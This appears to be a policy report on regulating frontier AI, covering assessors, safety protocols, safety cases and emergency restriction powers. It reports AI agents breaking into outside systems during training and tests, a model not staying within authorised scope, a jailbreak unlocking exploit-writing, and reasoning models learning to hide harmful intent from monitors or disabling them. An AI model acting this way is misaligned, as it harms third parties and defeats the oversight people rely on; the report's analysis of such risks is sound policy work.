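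Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety evidence, because the design and training methods that are valuable to competitors can also explain why a model behaves dangerously. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern about leaks. Such control can limit what the public learns. Transluce's agreement, for example, bars publication about internal-only models, the type for which outsiders have the least other information. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by giving officials the unredacted report and letting them challenge redactions in the public version, though a government office that holds several companies' secrets becomes an attractive target for spies.

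Few people can do this work. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident and spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take about 580 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours. The researchers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

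AI monitoring is still far from the bank supervision to which Anthropic compares it, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He has no special knowledge of METR's work, but the figures from the Hugging Face investigation support his argument. If a law required embedded teams at every large developer, those teams would at first compete for the same few experts, so the requirement should probably start with the highest tier.

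Outsiders who spend months inside a company can also come to depend on it. They need its permission for future work, get to know its staff and may hope for jobs there. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it. It would help to rotate the assessors' staff, to require a waiting period before they can join the company, and to bar the developer from ending an assessment early without telling the regulator why.

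The last problem is technical and affects every monitor. Monitors, often other AI models, read a reasoning model's written steps for signs of a harmful plan. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring. Training can make this worse, because if a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out and act on it anyway.

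A law should therefore not treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof of good behaviour. It could require developers to record what their agents do, including the commands they run and the systems they contact, because an agent can't enter someone else's network without taking actions, even if its written reasoning looks harmless. It could also require developers to measure how often monitors miss planted misbehaviour, and to repeat this for each new model, because a monitor that worked well on one model might fail on the next without anyone noticing.

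## What safety protocols could the law require of a developer?

Safety protocols are the steps a developer takes to prevent a failure or limit the damage. Existing laws mostly let developers choose these steps. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, takes the same approach. The bill lists subjects a framework must cover, such as the security of weights and the decision to use a model internally, but leaves the minimum standard for each to later regulations. A law for the highest capability tier could set some of these standards directly.

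### Securing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the safeguards on the developer's servers. The law could require a developer to limit which staff can reach the weights, have two people approve any copy, and cap how fast data can leave the machines that store them. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the storage system could send out only 20 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 100 days, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. The servers that answer customers have to send out more data, so they need other controls.

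An assessor could compare the list of people who have access to the weights with their current jobs, read the access logs, and ask security testers to try to copy a dummy file of the same size. If the testers fail, that is much better evidence of security than a written policy. However, the FRONTIER Act's provision covers only nonpublic weights, so a developer could guard a dangerous model for months and then publish it. A law would have to address publication in its rules on release.

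### Isolating training and tests

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026, it said that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised task or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. By November, it had concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI runs these models in sandboxes, inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the real one), on a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to get out of the sandboxes.

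A law could require at least two independent barriers and a new escape test for each more capable model, since a barrier that contained an earlier model may not contain a more capable one. An assessor could check the settings, the results of the escape tests and how quickly the developer closed any gaps. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines extend the tests to any service the model could access during training. The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which would let an assessor trust them after an incident.

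Strict isolation makes some useful abilities, such as research on the live web, hard to test. The law could allow exceptions for a short list of approved sites.

### Assessing risk before internal use

Employees often use a model before customers do and may give it access to source code or company systems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's practice is now broader than the framework. It conducts a safety review before internal use and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

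The law could require a developer to write a dated assessment before first using a model internally. The assessment would cover what the model can do, which systems it may reach, who can approve more access and what would make the company withdraw it. The timing is easy to check. If the assessment is dated 10 March and the logs record employees using the model on 3 March, the assessor can prove a breach without judging the assessment's quality. The law would also need to define internal use, or a company could describe months of practical work as research. One workable definition is any use in which the model can affect systems outside its sandbox.

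### A safety case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for developers to show why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

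The argument has to connect the test results to the conclusion. In a case for a training run, a developer might argue that isolation would stop most escape attempts and monitors would catch most of the rest. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of attempts and the monitors miss 5% of the resulting escapes. Then only 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000, would succeed unnoticed. But this assumes the two failures are unrelated. If an agent that breaks the isolation can also switch off the monitors, the figure is 1%, 20 times higher. An assessor would probably learn more from testing that assumption than from measuring either failure rate again.

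OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the proposed procedure. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. An assessor could read the dissent reports, check which objections led to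 changes, and ask whether anyone has ever used the veto.

These reviewers all work for OpenAI, however, and the guidelines do not cover internal use or release. A law could extend the duty to both and make the developer file each case with a regulator. The developer would not have to wait for approval, so this would not be a licensing system. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend its proposed international standards as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval.

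### Preventing misuse after release

The main safeguards against misuse are refusals, classifiers and checks on who is using the most sensitive functions. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. A developer could therefore concentrate these safeguards on help that is hard to get without the model.

An assessor should test these safeguards against a persistent attacker as well as single requests. In OpenAI's tests, about 8.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts got past Astra's own refusals. If a classifier stopped nine in ten of those, 0.85% of all attempts would succeed, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts and suspend the account. The assessor should also measure how many legitimate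 requests the safeguards block, because a developer could pass any test of refusals by making the model refuse every request.

Safeguards can also become inadequate when the product changes. The FRONTIER Act covers this with the term "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. But its definition is partly circular, since a change counts only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The responsible official would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

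### Responding to an incident

OpenAI's August standards set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after its activity is flagged. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is safer at night and at weekends, but a law should specify that staff must still resolve an alert after acknowledging it.

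The assessor could easily test compliance with an unannounced drill, such as planting a false alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response. These duties assume that the developer can stop its model, an ability that some bills would require separately.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, after the pause a developer should investigate the cause, promptly notify affected outsiders and report its findings publicly. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, and undo the effects. Of these steps, notifying outsiders is the most urgent to make compulsory, as OpenAI's late warning to the Australian government shows.

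### Which duty would have applied to Anthropic's evaluations?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

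Weight security and safeguards against misuse by customers were irrelevant, since nobody had stolen a model and no customer was involved. A safety case limited to training runs might not have covered the tests. The duty to isolate test environments would clearly have covered them, but a weak version might not have helped. The word "misconfigured" suggests that the actual set-up differed from the intended one, so Anthropic could have had a good isolation policy and still connected its models to real targets. A better rule would require an automatic check from inside the environment before each test, and an automatic stop if a model contacts any system outside an approved list. The developer would save the results of those checks as evidence for the assessor.

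The incident-response duty would also have mattered, because three to four months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure. But the definitions in current laws and bills might not cover such a case. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition but does not define loss of control. If a model was following its test instructions and the staff had connected it to the wrong systems, Anthropic could argue that it had never lost control. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would exclude more cases. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A simpler rule would make developers report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's system, even during a test.

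### Detailed rules or broad principles?

A statute could require "secure" test environments, or it could specify the number of barriers and how often to test them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues call these approaches principle-based and rule-based in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Rules give developers more certainty about what the law requires and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt more easily and suit a regulator that is unsure which behaviour would best serve its aim.

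For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding more rules over time. Meanwhile, they say, regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build expertise. They assume that risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law means. They accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

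In 2026, the assumptions still seem right for safety cases, which even OpenAI describes as unfinished, but less so for access logs, network barriers and dated approvals. These are ordinary security practices, so the law could already state them as rules. A developer could still follow a rule without achieving its purpose, for example by cutting off live internet access but leaving a supporting service through which agents can reach the outside. The law should therefore also include a broader duty to make sure that the isolation works.

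Principles without close oversight would be worse than either approach, because the developer would decide what its own duties meant. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and a watchdog read the same safety commitment differently, shows how this can happen. The FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches by having the official who writes the minimum requirements review them every year. That is sensible in principle, but the new office would have to write its first rules before it had much experience of what works.

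### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

A developer could follow every protocol and still have a dangerous model, so the law also needs a standard for when safeguards are good enough. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, this is the test that verifiers would apply, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. In its simplest form, the model passes if

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × loss

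Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits but could cause a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, a round figure close to those American agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The model then passes if the probability of the pandemic is below 0.2%, or one in 500. The table compares this standard with a fixed ceiling of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

| Estimated probability | Expected loss | Benefits outweigh risk? | Below the ceiling? |
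|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $0.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | No | No |

Two experts who estimated 0.1% and 0.5% would reach opposite verdicts under the bill's standard. A single expert could also reach either verdict, because the bill does not specify whether she should average the figures she considers possible or report one best guess. If she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the true figure, the average is 0.505%, which gives an expected loss of $50.5 billion, and the model fails. If she instead reports a best guess between the two, such as 0.1%, it passes.

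The standard also permits more danger from a more profitable model. If the expected benefits rose to $100 billion, the permitted probability would rise from 0.2% to 1%, although the people who would die might receive none of those benefits. The standard also may not require safeguards that cost far less than the losses they would prevent. A model with a probability of 0.15% would meet the original 0.2% limit, with an expected loss of $15 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the probability to 0.015% would avoid $13.5 billion of that loss, but the developer could omit it. British health and safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

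A ceiling on risk avoids some of these problems because the decision does not depend on sales forecasts, and both experts in the example would reject the model. But it would also rule out a medical model that saved far more lives than it put at risk. The ceiling should apply to all of a developer's models together, because if it applied to each one separately, twenty models at the limit would carry a combined risk of about 0.2%.

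A ceiling on risk still requires evidence that the developer has met it. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Testers can run that many trials on a network barrier, but not on a pandemic. The law could therefore set numerical limits for things assessors can measure, such as the share of planted escape attempts that monitors miss, and require developers to reduce the remaining risk as far as practicable. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the revised bill had no public text, so Congress still has time to change the standard.

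### Should the law enforce companies' promises?

Developers have made their promises to halt development more conditional. The early policies that METR compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as quoted by AiNews. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

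Anthropic denies that this weakened its commitment to safety. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. That disclosure makes its confidence in its guardrails less convincing, although a faulty test set-up does not prove that a model is misaligned. Anthropic has also shown that it can slow down without a pledge. InfoCom reports that the company delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident.

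OpenAI's safety-case proposal specifies who may stop a training run but not how much evidence they should demand. Anthropic's original pledge specified what had to happen if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic itself judged whether they were. A law could combine the two by requiring a pause when an outside assessor rejects a safety case.

Companies sometimes break voluntary promises, which is one reason to legislate. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. About six unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that the company never provided it.

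Competition is a better reason, because it affects even companies that intend to keep their word. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring costs about 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on monitored inference would pay about $200 million for monitoring, while a less careful competitor could spend nothing. OpenAI's leaders argue that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, although their proposal does not settle how the standards would be enforced.

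The main argument against making companies' safety promises legally binding is that they will promise less. OpenAI (2026) already distinguishes its legal obligations from internal practices that go further, and its lawyers would have good reason to cut those practices if a court could enforce them. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, also warns that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could face legal challenges. Representative Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), replies in effect that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road".

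Legislators can reduce the first problem by writing minimum duties into the statute, so that a company gains nothing by making its own framework vaguer. The company could still promise more without each extra promise becoming a legal duty. A compulsory pause should not copy Anthropic's exception for close competition. That exception would suspend the duty when it is most needed, because companies are most tempted to continue with weak safeguards when a competitor is close behind.

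## When could a government restrict or stop a model?

A law could restrict a model in several ways, including a compulsory pause in training. The mildest restriction is staged access, which gives a capability to vetted users first, and to others later or never. A government could also attach conditions to release, such as requiring the developer to install a classifier before selling the model. Under prior licensing, the developer may not train or release a model until an official approves it. A suspension stops a model temporarily, a recall withdraws one that customers already have, and a prohibition bans a whole class of models.

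| Restriction | Law in force | Bills in Congress | Voluntary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | No general duty | A FRONTIER Act order could limit who uses a model | Mythos Preview; Astra's cyber functions |
| Conditions on release | EU AI Act; in California, the developer's own framework | FRONTIER Act | Fable's extra safeguards |
| Prior licence | China, for some public services; US export licences, as used in June 2026 | Not in the FRONTIER or Kill Switch Acts | None |
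| Suspension | EU, on its own market; South Korea, for violations | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's pauses in training |
| Recall | EU, on its own market | Both Acts could end access to a hosted model | None |
| Prohibition | None based on general capability | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None |

### Staged access without a law

Developers have voluntarily staged access to some of their strongest models. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Anthropic at first limited Mythos to partners who would use it to secure critical software. Such limits give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. In September 2026, OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and made the public version refuse requests for them.

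OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release without a government order. However, OpenAI can reverse the decision at any time, and shelving a release doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model.

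The limited release of GPT-5.6 was less clearly voluntary. The White House asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. An informal request requires no written reasons and has no end date, and a company has little to challenge in court because it could in theory have refused. But a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse, so a request can restrict a model almost as effectively as an order while giving the company fewer rights.

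### Should access depend on the user?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a public system of staged access. They separate the question of how capable a model may become from the question of who may use it, and divide AI systems into three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** is for students, teachers and the public. Its abilities are deliberately limited, people can use it anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
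- **AI for Exploration** is for researchers, software developers and businesses. As the system's abilities increase, users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. They use it through a hosted service that records their activity, and nobody can download the weights.

A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so calling a powerful model educational would not lower its tier. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it is deployed. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with authority to take outside actions. Levels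 3 and 4 move a system towards the top tier even if its other abilities are modest.

Claude Opus 5.5 could well reach level 3, given its long unsupervised run for Clio. If it did, ordinary subscribers might lose access to a product already on sale. That seems too strict for most uses of the model, and it would be better to apply the top tier to particular functions, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Students could then use the model to write essays or check code, while only vetted security teams could use it to build exploits.

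Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers, because nobody verifies developers' own classifications and statutory thresholds are slow and coarse. They accept that tiered access would not eliminate misuse. An identity check shows who has opened an account, but a vetted employee can still misuse it or have the password stolen.

### Would a licence have helped?

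Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, and Anderljung and colleagues discussed a similar licensing regime for frontier models in their 2023 white paper. Licensing requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before any customer can misuse it. But it also delays harmless models and favours companies that can afford a long application. Governments also have few officials who can judge the evidence developers would submit.

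No US law requires a general licence to train or release a frontier model. China's security assessments for some public AI services come closer to a licence requirement, but they deal mostly with content.

The case of Claude Fable 5 suggests that a licensing review would miss some problems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before release. Three days after release, the US government ordered restrictions because of a technique for bypassing those safeguards. A 60-day licensing review would have delayed the release from 9 June to 8 August and might still not have found the technique. A government that issues licences therefore also needs the power to act after release.

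### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

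Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. The directive itself did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic said that the letter cited national security without giving details. The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, and CNN learned that this partner was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Amazon's report more narrowly, saying that the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and that it had written code showing how to exploit one of them. A senior official gave a different reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin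 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

Anthropic disputed the facts and the procedure. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, disabling Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model resist every jailbreak, and that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

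Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. The company complied with the directive while it negotiated.

On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could approve each organisation that used it. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

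Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to search for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic's own, longer list of commitments includes giving the government early access to some future models and their safeguards, providing staff to help with evaluations and computing power for joint research, and working on a voluntary industry standard. Several of these commitments have little to do with Amazon's technique. Anthropic may have wanted to offer them anyway, since it already worked with the government on testing, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its best products were offline.

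### Does export law cover access to a model?

American export law controls goods, software and technology that leave the country. It can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. These rules fit model weights fairly well, because a company can send weights abroad as a file, but they fit hosted models less well, because customers only exchange text with a server and never receive the weights. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised that providing computing power to foreign customers over the internet was not in itself an export.

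The government could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, such as working exploit code, and that Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter. That argument might justify blocking particular answers, but it is a weaker basis for cutting off a foreign customer who uses the model to summarise meetings. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and tells companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

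The controls ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered the question. Anthropic would have struggled to get a full court review, because the export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

Nationality was also a poor measure of danger. The directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a French safety researcher at Anthropic. Some of the people best able to repair the safeguards might have been foreign staff. A law for dangerous models could instead restrict the risky function for everyone except the people fixing it.

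### How the FRONTIER Act's emergency order would work

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every developer with a model above 10^26 operations, including smaller developers that would have no independent verifier. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a specified safeguard is missing, so it would not have to shut down the whole model.

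The usual procedure starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer must first receive notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary decides that the danger leaves no time for this, the order can take effect at once, but the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order must describe the source of the risk, the restrictions and what would end them. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also describe how.

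A provisional order lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proof and must show the developer all the information behind the order. The standard is "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. In federal contracting rules, the term means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read it the same way here, the Secretary would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

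To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in effect. The final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, it also requires a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A provisional order followed by a final order and three renewals could therefore restrict a model for 405 days.

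The developer can apply at any time for the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. It can also challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but in most cases only after a final order. The court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. It would mainly check whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison.

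The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm could be years away. Congress could narrow the definition by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

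### The June case under the FRONTIER Act

| | What happened in June 2026 | What the bill would require |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A letter without details of the concern | A written description of the risk and the basis for the order |
| Notice | Anthropic reported none | Notice and a chance to cure, or a written explanation of why there was no time |
| Restriction | All foreign nationals | Any group or use, or the whole model |
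| Way to end it | Negotiation | Published or private orders alike must state the conditions |
| Hearing | None reported | On request, with the burden of proof on the Secretary |
| Congress | No notice mentioned in Anthropic's account | A copy of the order within three days |

If Lutnick had served a provisional order on 12 June, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. If it had made the request on the last day, a decision would have been due by 22 July, and the provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July unless a final order replaced it. The actual controls ended on 30 June, before either July date. The dispute could therefore have ended without a court examining the evidence, much as it did under export law.

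Anthropic's quickest remedy would have been to apply to have the order lifted. An application on 13 June would have required an answer by 27 June, three days before the controls ended. The written reasons would also have helped immediately, because Anthropic could have started work on the right safeguard without guessing what the government had found.

The Secretary would have had more trouble proving the danger. She or he would have needed evidence connecting Amazon's technique to a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. That would have been very hard to show if the vulnerabilities were simple and previously known, as Anthropic said. The government might have had other evidence, but it would have had to disclose whatever it relied on at a hearing.

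Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same might not have settled the matter. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available", which seems to exclude help that anyone can get from GPT-5.5. But a separate exclusion for information that people can already find applies only if the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model". The government could use this to argue that Congress did not want developers to justify one dangerous model by pointing to another. The bill should state whether officials must compare a model with its competitors, because developers will argue in almost every case that other models can do the same.

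The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other restrictions on that ground would be unenforceable. However, an official could cite national security, as the June directive did, without mentioning a catastrophe. A developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Congress could close this gap by applying this rule to any order that restricts a model because of its dangerous capabilities, whatever reason the official gives.

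### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can accept a provider's commitments and make them binding.

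The provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU courts and ask them to suspend it, which the FRONTIER Act would generally not allow for the first 45 days. The EU also sets no fixed threshold of deaths or damage for using its power, so the Commission could act against smaller dangers, though its measures must be proportionate.

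The Commission could not have used these powers in the June case, because they took effect only on 2 August 2026. In a similar case now, it could ask Anthropic to withdraw a model from Europe or add a safeguard there, but it could not stop American customers from using the model. Its powers are less certain while a model is still in testing, because of the dispute over whether the AI Act applies before release. The American bill would clearly cover training and internal use.

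### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) emergency power to order developers to restrict or stop a model. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that this includes the ability to stop new requests, block users, cut a system's computing power and disable particular abilities. The developer would carry out any order, and officials could check compliance through audits and inspections but would not control the servers.

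The bill covers a system only if the computing power to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. DHS could act after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors. It could also act if unintended behaviour by an AI had already caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. These harm thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the FRONTIER Act would allow an order based on risk alone.

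The restriction would have to match the severity and urgency of the incident, so DHS might first disable one function and order a full shutdown only if that failed. Broadband Breakfast reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

This power would probably not have applied to Fable 5 in June, because Amazon's researchers had persuaded the model to help them. That was a failure of safeguards against misuse and does not suggest that the model had escaped anyone's control. The bill might not apply to the Hugging Face attack either, because it excludes incidents in structured tests and covers only systems offered to outside users. The bill's most useful part may be the duty to build and keep the controls, since an order to disable one dangerous function is of little use if the developer can only switch off everything.

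### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Casar goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The pause would apply without the government having to prove that a particular model was dangerous, which would avoid the delays and disputes of emergency orders. It could also prevent a dangerous model from being built, whereas an order against a finished model comes after the weights exist.

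The pause's breadth is also its main weakness. At the House version's threshold of 10^25 operations, it would cover models well below the American frontier threshold, including some that might be useful in medicine or for finding software flaws. It could also miss a smaller model trained using a larger one. A pause makes sense if the next generation of models could cause an irreversible disaster and nobody can reliably test for that danger. If tests can identify the dangerous models, targeted restrictions would prevent much of the harm while blocking fewer useful models.

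### Where the bills stood in December 2026

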